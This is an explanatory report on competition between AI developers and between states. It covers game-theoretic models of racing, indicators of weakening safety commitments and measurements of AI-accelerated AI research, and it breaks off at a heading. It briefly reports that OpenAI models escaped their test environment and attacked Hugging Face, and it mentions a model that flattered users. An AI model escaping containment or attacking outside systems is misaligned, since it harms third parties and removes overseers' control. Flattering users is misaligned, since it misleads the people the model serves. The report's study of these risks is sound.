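# Monitoring and Verifying the Risks of Competition Between AI Developers and Between States

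## Why can competition between AI developers be a danger in itself?

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. Familiar examples are the companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines the term more precisely. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who trains, or sets out to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

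Under some conditions, competition between these organisations becomes a race, in which each gains by being first and can save time by doing less safety work. An AI developer might do less testing for dangerous behaviour, guard a model less carefully against theft, or release it despite bad test results. How much the winner gains is debatable. The entry on AI races at the EA Forum, an online discussion site, describes a "winner-take-all" contest. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, prefer "winner takes more", and they allow that the race may have no end point, in which case developers would be competing to stay ahead.

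A race can produce collective risk, which arises from how several actors respond to one another and does not show up in any single actor's report. Outsiders who want to know about this risk depend on what the racers disclose. Transparency means making information available to others, whether or not they can confirm it, as when a restaurant posts its cleaning schedule in the window. Verification means giving another party evidence for a claim that does not rest on the claimant's word, such as what a health inspector sees after walking into the kitchen unannounced and opening the fridges.

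Specialists rate the danger highly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds, in which panellists could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race in which haste makes unsafe releases more likely, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest average severity score. Assuming no new safeguards, the panel gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, where a catastrophe could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Those two thresholds are far apart, and Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies. When the experts assumed practical countermeasures, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 10% or less, while five other risks stayed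 above 10%.

### Why each developer goes fast

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between working carefully and going fast. The illustrative scores below show how good each result is from each developer's own point of view. A's score comes first, and higher is better.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end with 2 each, though both would have preferred 3 each. This can happen even if neither is reckless or badly informed. Game theorists call this situation the prisoner's dilemma.

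The textbook version assumes that both sides choose at the same time, that nobody can enforce an agreement between them, and that they play once. Simultaneous choice matters least. If B could watch A choose first, B would still go fast, and A would know it. Enforcement matters much more. If a regulator took 1.5 points from any developer that went fast, going fast would yield 2.5 against a careful rival, compared with 3 for being careful, and 0.5 against a fast rival, compared with 1 for being careful. Both developers would then choose care without having to trust each other.

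Repeated play helps for a different reason. Each developer can respond in later rounds if the other rushes now. Suppose each is careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast in every later round. A developer that goes fast first scores 4 once and 2 in every round after that, whereas if both stay careful, each scores 3 every round. With these scores, staying careful is the better choice whenever the chance of another round is above one half. But if both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to be careful in that round. That removes the reason to be careful in the round before, and so on back to the first. The threat also works only if each developer notices when the other has sped up.

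An ordinary repeated game may not describe AI competition very well. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a contest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In this model, the game ends when AGI arrives. If the prize for rushing outweighs the danger, future rewards do less to restrain competitors as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in the current round, so restraint would be weakest when AGI is close.

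In their model, the outcome also depends heavily on the size of the danger. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and if either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents the shared risk of catastrophe. W is the value of coming first, L is the value of coming second, and x is the chance, below one half, that a slower country still beats a faster one. A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(W − L) and loses c. If W = 10, L = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. When c is 1, each country benefits from accelerating, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, a country that accelerates alone ends up worse off, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that slows down alone gives the other the lead without removing the shared danger.

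Game theorists call this second situation a coordination game. One well-known form is the stag hunt, in which hunters can bring down a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post from August 2026, gives a simple test for which game applies. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster, mutual restraint is stable once the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% for someone who thinks disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% for someone who thinks it is nine times as bad. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar view of races between states, which they call a trust dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

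People can accept the same logic and still disagree about the race, because they disagree about how likely and how bad a disaster would be. In September 2026, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported calls to slow down from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Such calls do not show whether the companies think they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in both games each player would rather that everyone took care than that no one did. Solving a prisoner's dilemma requires penalties or the prospect of many future rounds, whereas in a stag hunt good enough evidence that the other side is holding back would be enough.

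### How small risks add up

Collective risk can be large even when each developer's share seems small. If five developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance that all five get through a year safely is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. Every developer could truthfully report 2%, but a reader who took any one report as the total risk would underestimate it almost fivefold. Over ten years at the same rate, the chance of at least one disaster is about 64%.

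Real risks are not independent, and this can make the total risk higher or lower. If all five developers rely on the same flawed safety method, their failures will tend to coincide. In the extreme case, where they all fail together or not at all, the yearly chance of any disaster falls to 2%, but all five disasters would happen at once. Competitive pressure can raise the 2% itself. Suppose one developer cuts its testing and its own risk doubles to 4%. It would calculate that the total rises from 9.6% to 11.5%, which its managers might think tolerable. If the other four then cut their testing to keep up, and their risks double too, the total is 18.5%, and the first developer's risk assessment would have left out the extra seven percentage points.

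There is some evidence that developers respond to one another in this way. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had safety policies that allowed them to relax safeguards if others did. He adds that outside testing before a release now took days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage grants that better procedures explain part of that change, but if they explained all of it, fewer known or easily found flaws should have reached the public. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. The clauses in the safety policies are stronger evidence than a few such episodes, which are suggestive but could also result from ordinary haste.

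Several developers can create collective risk even without competitive pressure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) invoke the "unilateralist's curse", which means that when several actors judge for themselves what is safe, the least cautious one determines the outcome for everyone. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, there is about a 41% chance that at least one will approve it.

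### Companies and states

Companies compete for revenue, customers, and scarce staff and chips. A company that loses may fail, but its employees find other jobs and its country survives. Courts and regulators have authority over all the firms in one jurisdiction and can in principle impose the fine that changed the payoff table. But antitrust law can also be an obstacle, since it restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Outsiders can see release dates, prices and many test results, because companies have products to sell. Models that a company uses only internally are much harder to observe.

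When states compete, the stakes include military security and perhaps survival. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless computing projects, but think either might risk war to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage. No higher authority could punish either state for cheating. AI progress is also hard to observe. Large computing sites and chip factories leave visible traces, but nobody can count AI capability the way analysts count missiles. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Brundage, notes that the progress that matters is in datasets, private code and computing clusters.

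Races between companies and races between states can turn into each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing exercises in which some races stayed between companies, some were between state-backed companies, and a large minority became direct contests between states, often after a government nationalised its developers.

### Is "race" the right description?

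Competition can also reward safety. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not race to the bottom because regulation, lawsuits and customers make them pay for failures. In the terms of the payoff table, going fast costs them more than it earns. Being first may also be worth less than it seems, because a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways AI could cause catastrophe, likewise cautions that competition does not always reduce safety and that any effect needs to be shown in the particular setting.

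This is a good objection to treating every rivalry as a race, but it is weaker for frontier AI. Askell and colleagues themselves think the usual incentives for safety are weaker there. Buyers can't judge how safe a model is, and often its maker can't either. Much of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers. A company also can't pay damages beyond what it owns, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the worst disasters.

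The other objection is that people call AI development a "race" because doing so serves their interests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how American officials and AI firms use the contest with China to argue against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the way to win was to out-innovate China and spare developers "European-style regulations". Rendall and colleagues agree that much of the lobbying comes from an industry that stands to gain. They add that China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and that Washington has loosened its limits on chip sales to China. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same writers, raises the same doubt. However, public behaviour is weak evidence of what a government does in secret, and calling the contest a race could be accurate even if it serves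 the industry's interests.

Doubts about whether there is a race mostly concern states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic of the US-China story who accepts that there is a race to AGI but says it is between companies, most of them American. That seems the best-supported reading. It isn't very reassuring, because in a stag hunt a false belief is enough to start a race. A government that expects its rival to speed up has reason to speed up itself, and the rival then has reason to follow. Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race could push China into one.

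Whether competition has become dangerous is a question of fact, and answering it takes three kinds of work. The first is noticing the danger while there is still time to act, which requires knowing what signs to look for. The second is getting the information, much of which is held by companies and governments that have reasons to keep it secret. The third is checking that information, because most of what outsiders hear about the race comes from the competitors themselves.

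## Which signs show that competition is becoming dangerous?

An indicator is an observable quantity or event that provides evidence for or against competition having become dangerous. Outsiders need indicators because they can't see internal decisions, such as a manager's decision to skip a test before a rival's launch. They can instead look at how close the competitors are to each other, how much they put into safety, whether they weaken earlier promises, and how governments behave.

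### How much does one alarm mean?

Suppose competition is dangerous in 10% of months, and an indicator goes off in 80% of the dangerous months and 20% of the harmless ones. Over 1,000 months, the indicator would go off in 80 of the 100 dangerous months and 180 of the 900 harmless ones. Since 80 of the 260 alarms would be real, an alarm would mean about a 31% chance of danger. That is about three times the starting figure and a good reason to investigate further, even though most alarms would be false.

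A second indicator with the same error rates helps a lot if it is independent, meaning that the two don't tend to make their mistakes together. It goes off in 64 of the 80 months when the first gave a real alarm and in 36 of the 180 months when the first gave a false one. The chance of danger is therefore 64% when both go off. When only one does, the chance is 10%, the same as before checking either indicator.

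Indicators can easily fail to be independent. For example, two newspapers that rely on the same leaked memo count as one indicator. Suppose that, because of a shared source, the second alarm follows the first in 72 of the 80 cases where the danger is real and 108 of the 180 where it is not. The chance of danger after both alarms is then 40%, only slightly higher than after one alarm.

An event that rarely happens when competition is harmless can be more informative than a sensitive indicator. For illustration, if an event occurs in 40% of dangerous months but only 2% of harmless ones, seeing it raises the chance of danger from 10% to 69%. Not seeing it lowers the chance only to about 6%, so its absence is weak evidence of safety. Nobody has measured such error rates for AI races, but analysts can still judge a real indicator by asking how often it would appear if competition were harmless.

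### How close are the competitors?

A close race puts more pressure on safety work, because a developer with a three-month lead can't spend six months on testing and still be first, as one with a two-year lead could.

The most widely published measure of closeness compares closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Analysts take the best open model's score and check how long ago the best closed model reached it. The research group Epoch AI has done this several times and lists the results in *Open-weight models*. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used an index of general capability in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* and found an average gap since January of eight points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Lee and Barry (2026) did the same for hacking and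 related skills in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

| Source | Date | Skills compared | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
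| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The gap in general skills was about the same in December 2026 as fourteen months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in cyber skills through most of 2025, so by its tests that gap had narrowed. Lee and Barry's later figure doesn't show that it widened again, because they used a different index and a newer open model.

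Short-term movements in these figures mean little. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) observes that the gap resets with every release cycle. It widens while closed developers release new models and shrinks when an open one appears. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a trend line to predict when the gap would close. On that day, Raschka found that the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was still 93 days behind, and that Ergo, from the American company Amazon, was 177 days behind.

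The gap is also an imperfect measure of pressure, for two reasons. First, it compares leaders with followers, whereas the pressure on a leading company comes mostly from other leaders. In Mozilla's ranking for 1 September 2026, the top four models were all closed. Second, a follower that learns by copying could stay three months behind for years without threatening to take the lead.

The figures also leave out models that developers haven't released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company testing a model called Astra in August, before the public could use it. A small gap would be common in harmless competition too, so by itself it is only weak evidence of danger. It is more useful for interpreting other signs, since a cut in testing is more worrying when rivals are close behind.

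### Are developers putting less into safety?

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the summer, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model gets rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. A two-week pause would use up about 15% of a 93-day lead, which is significant in a close race.

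OpenAI also estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model use it was monitoring. Monitoring's share of the company's total compute, meaning the chips and processing power it uses to train and run models, could be much smaller. If the monitored work used a tenth of that total, monitoring would use about 2%. An outsider would need the total to know how much of its resources the company puts into safety, and would need it every quarter to see a trend.

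Changes in safety staffing are just as hard to interpret. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denies. By both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle areas such as biological and cyber risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so a count of safety staff would show no change, though a count of safety teams might show a cut. TNW also offers a favourable interpretation, that risk analysts may do better work when they sit beside the engineers. Because TNW relied on the Financial Times, the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

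Late safety documents are easy to count, but the count can mislead because the company usually sets the deadline. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It said the extra days had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't rush. The reason was sensible and the delay trivial, but an observer who counted only missed deadlines would have recorded an improvement after the change, even if Anthropic then tested half as often.

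Time spent on testing before release would be the most direct measure, but the public evidence for it is poor. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which the company credits to automation, but this evidence is second-hand. A figure for shortened safety testing deserves no weight unless a reader can trace it to a dated company document or a named person with direct knowledge. Miles Brundage's comparison of days or weeks with many months comes from a named expert, but it is too coarse to show changes from one model to the next. A usable record would give, for each model, the date testers received the version later released, the release date, and the hours testers worked in between.

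### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the protections they will put in place before building or releasing more dangerous models. Some of these promises depend on what competitors do. These conditional clauses are unusually good evidence because anyone can read them and compare versions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area before releasing it. For "Critical" capability, the company must also have safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, adds an exception. If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", then "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI sets itself four conditions for doing so: it must rigorously confirm that the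 risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The exception still seems to apply. In May 2026 OpenAI described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it said it would revise the framework, but on 1 September *Path to Astra* still used it to classify Astra as OpenAI's first model with Critical cyber capability, and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

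A rival may already have met the condition for the exception. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was a few months behind the leading American models on cyber and biology tasks. TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of the tasks the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, which covered offensive hacking and biology with possible military uses. OpenAI decides whether GLM-5.2 counts as a "high-risk system", but it has promised to announce any use of the exception. A developer would seldom make such an announcement when competition is harmless, so it would be one of the rare events that should greatly raise an observer's estimate of the danger. OpenAI's measures in August 2026 went in the opposite direction.

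Anthropic's framework has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and gave technical reasons. In February 2026 it made a larger change, rewriting the policy and dropping the commitment to pause. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

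Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations. It argues that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

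Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with promises that apply only in certain circumstances. One promise applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development as needed to make a strong case for safety, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". With gaps as short as those in the table, that evidence would be hard to find. Another promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. It will then match or exceed their protections, delaying development if necessary. A single secretive competitor could prevent this promise from ever applying. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these circumstances hold.

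It is debatable how much the rewrite weakened the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. An April 2026 update also made clear that the company may pause even when the policy does not require it. But Anthropic has now used its right to revise the policy, which is stronger evidence of pressure than merely having that right, and an executive gave competition as a reason. This is the clearest sign of competitive pressure among the 2026 indicators, though it concerns what the company will promise and not yet how carefully it works.

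### What are governments doing?

For states, the warning signs are growing secrecy, closer ties between AI developers and armed forces, a build-up of compute, and officials who cite a rival as the reason to drop a rule. Procurement notices, budgets and official speeches provide partial evidence of these signs, and satellite images can reveal large computing sites. But no single measure summarises state behaviour the way a lag in months summarises the gap between models.

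If the US or British government kept testing foreign AI models but stopped publishing the results, that would suggest it had begun to treat a rival's progress as a military secret. In 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an assessment of GLM-5.2. It found the model about level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, and about level on cyber skills with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The British institute also published its comparison.

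Rhetoric is easier to collect than evidence of what governments do, but it is a worse guide. Washington talks of a race with China, yet it has loosened its limits on chip sales. Observers would do better to count rules that a government dropped while naming a rival as the reason. Companies also talk in national terms. In *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. That is evidence of how a company sees governments, but only weak evidence of what governments are doing. The signs from 2026 are too mixed to support a confident conclusion about states.

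### Competition or better tools?

If a developer tested one model for 40 days and the next for 25, competition might explain the difference, but so might automated tests that do the same work faster. This attribution problem affects every indicator of safety effort. According to TNW, OpenAI described its July reorganisation as streamlining, and it came ahead of an expected stock market listing. These commercial reasons could explain the reorganisation without any pressure from rivals.

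Comparing testing times before and after a rival's release can help separate the causes. Better tools should shorten testing gradually, whatever rivals do, while competitive pressure should shorten it most just after a release. A comparison group makes this evidence more convincing. Suppose a second developer uses the same testing tools but sells in a market where no rival has released anything, and its testing time falls from 40 days to 32 over the same period. Better tools then plausibly explain eight days of the first developer's 15-day reduction, and competition might explain the other seven. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

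Comparing testing times at a developer facing a rival's release and one that isn't depends on the two being otherwise alike, but frontier developers all watch the same rivals. Comparing tests within one company may work better. Some tests delay a launch, while others, such as routine checks on models already in use, do not. Better tools should shorten both kinds, whereas pressure to release should mostly shorten the tests that delay the launch.

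Another clue, as Brundage argued, is whether users find more serious flaws after release.

Even so, the answers will be rough, partly because each company releases only a few major models a year. Managers often know that a rival's launch is coming and may hurry beforehand, which would make the "before" period look rushed too. Several companies may also launch at the same time because they all received new chips, and observers making a simple comparison would mistake that for a response to one another. To avoid seeing what they expect, observers can at least choose the measure and the dates before they look at the data.

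A company's explanation for dropping a promise can help, but the company may choose the most flattering one. Blaming rivals sounds better than admitting that the promise was too expensive. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic cited both a lack of effective regulation and heightened competition. These reasons are related, since binding rules would also restrain rivals.

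### What happens when an indicator becomes a target?

Once people judge developers by an indicator, developers have a reason to improve the number without improving what it is meant to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. A company could lengthen its official testing period by counting from the first tests of an unfinished version of the model. It could also count ordinary security engineers as safety staff, or publish a thin safety document on time instead of a thorough one late.

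Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared the two on 17 benchmarks. Open models were about four to six months behind on the nine whose questions are public, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. One possible explanation is that developers of open models train on the public questions, or on similar material, so their scores overstate their ability. The private tests might also happen to cover skills at which open models are weaker, so the difference is only suggestive. If training on public questions does explain it, a government that relied on the public scores would think the race was closer than it is, and might speed up for no reason.

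Keeping tests private and changing them occasionally makes them harder to game, though outsiders then have to trust tests they cannot inspect. Using several indicators from different families also helps, because a developer would have to manipulate all of them at once. Some indicators are also harder to fake than others. A halted training run is better evidence of restraint than a new safety team, because a company can easily rename an existing team but loses time against its rivals when it stops a large run. This holds only if someone other than the developer can confirm that the run stopped.

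## How can outsiders measure how fast AI is speeding up AI research?

AI research acceleration is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up the development of better AI. A developer with a factor of 2 makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two without that assistance.

AI that speeds up AI research can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its rival, and AI then doubles only the leader's pace. Over the next year, the leader makes 24 months of progress at the old pace and the rival makes 12, so the lead grows from three months of progress to 15. Measuring the lead in calendar time can hide this growth. If closed models start improving twice as fast and the best open model stays 93 days behind them, the gap in ability doubles.

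Outsiders also have less time to react. If a legislature needs a year to pass a rule, models will change as much in that year as they used to in two. The speed-up factor may also rise, because better models are more helpful. If it were 2, 3 and 4.5 in successive half-years, a developer would make 4.75 years' worth of progress in 18 months. If this goes far enough, it leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own improved successors with little human work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress gives superintelligence within a year. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, are more cautious. They think at least some speed-up is plausible, but that scarce compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could reduce it.

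### What can people measure?

"Speed-up" can refer to how fast someone writes code, how much research that person gets done, or how fast the company's models improve. The amount of code can increase eightfold while the pace of progress less than doubles, so outsiders need to know which of these a figure describes.

Benchmark trends come closest to measuring progress directly. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data on each of four measures of AI capability, then compared how well the curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. But a benchmark trend doesn't show what caused it, and benchmarks stop being useful once models can do nearly all the tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier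 models, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Staff surveys are easy to run, but their results are hard to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company's own assessment of how dangerous its models and practices are, and found that the staff survey had too few respondents, too few answer options and problematic framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". After a later survey gave a median fourfold productivity gain, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it.

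Controlled trials avoid this reliance on opinion. In early 2025, METR randomly assigned developers' software tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. This result is a strong reason to distrust self-reports, but it is little evidence about today's models, and some of the error came from the developers' inexperience with AI. METR later found that it could not run such a trial again because developers so disliked working without AI.

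Researchers can also look for results outside the companies. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether AI had raised the rate of discovery. Outsiders can repeat this kind of check without a company's permission, but it can't detect advances that a company keeps secret.

Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics because they think no single one is reliable. One is the capital share of research spending, which would rise if companies spent more on computing relative to people. Another is how researchers divide their time. Some metrics concern safety more directly. Chan and colleagues would worry if companies let AI make more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, even if neither change looked alarming alone. They also want companies to compare how much AI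 speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. Outsiders could start by estimating headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources, but most of the other figures have to come from the companies.

### From more code to more research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa worked out what this might mean for a researcher's total output. The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard economic model of production that needs more than one input:

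research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of research time spent on coding before AI. Suppose β is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If code rises to 8 and other work stays at 1, output becomes 8^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 2.83. Eight times as much code therefore produces a little under three times as much research, because thinking, planning and talking to colleagues have not become faster.

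The answer depends heavily on β. If coding took 30% of the time, the result would be 1.87, and if it took 70%, the result would be 4.29. Kwa used 50% because that was roughly the median estimate among the people asked.

Whether code can substitute for other work matters less. Kwa's answer stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about this. If code can't substitute for other work, researchers move their time to whatever is holding them up, so an eightfold rise in code means that each hour of coding has become much more productive. If it can, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough to produce the same rise.

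However, these estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers using AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. If the figure at Anthropic were 1.83, the eightfold increase would shrink to about 4.4, and the Cobb-Douglas estimate to about 2.1. Researchers may also be producing code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams a project's tasks. Such code is useful, but worth less than the code that runs an important experiment. People may also write more code because it has become more fun.

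Kwa's central estimate is that AI coding tools multiply a researcher's output by about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with the modelling and the conclusion. An outsider with only the line count can't settle the disagreement. Anthropic could help by publishing how its researchers now spend their time and how much of the new code is important.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which need chips. If a researcher can code an experiment in an afternoon instead of a week but still has to wait for chips to run it, progress speeds up less than coding does.

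Kwa uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, multiplying researchers' output by 2.83 raises the pace by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. Doubling the pace would require multiplying researchers' output by about 3.5.

Cotra, who also works at METR, estimates a much higher requirement. AI models improve partly because companies use more training compute and partly because researchers find better methods. If each contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing at the same rate, progress from better methods must triple for total progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these two matter equally, tripling progress from better methods takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra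 estimates the required labour speed-up as four to nine times at the start and perhaps ten times now, because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Researchers might need to work 3.5 or 10 times faster to double progress, depending on how progress is modeled. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That fits Cotra's estimate well, but staff voted with emoji reactions on a workplace chat service. Measuring the company's progress directly would be better, but this requires data on models it hasn't released.

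### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic let METR look at such data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they also saw measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

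*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. But METR did learn when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which matters because a model can help with research inside the company before outsiders know it exists.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast AECI rose before and after October 2025.

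| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to earlier |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate. Brinsa explains that it covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also changes with assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 therefore reflects the uncertainty better. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

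Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. This judgement rested partly on evidence that isn't public. It applies only to "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and gradable answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher on staff said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea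 took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another staff member thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

### What do readers have to take on trust?

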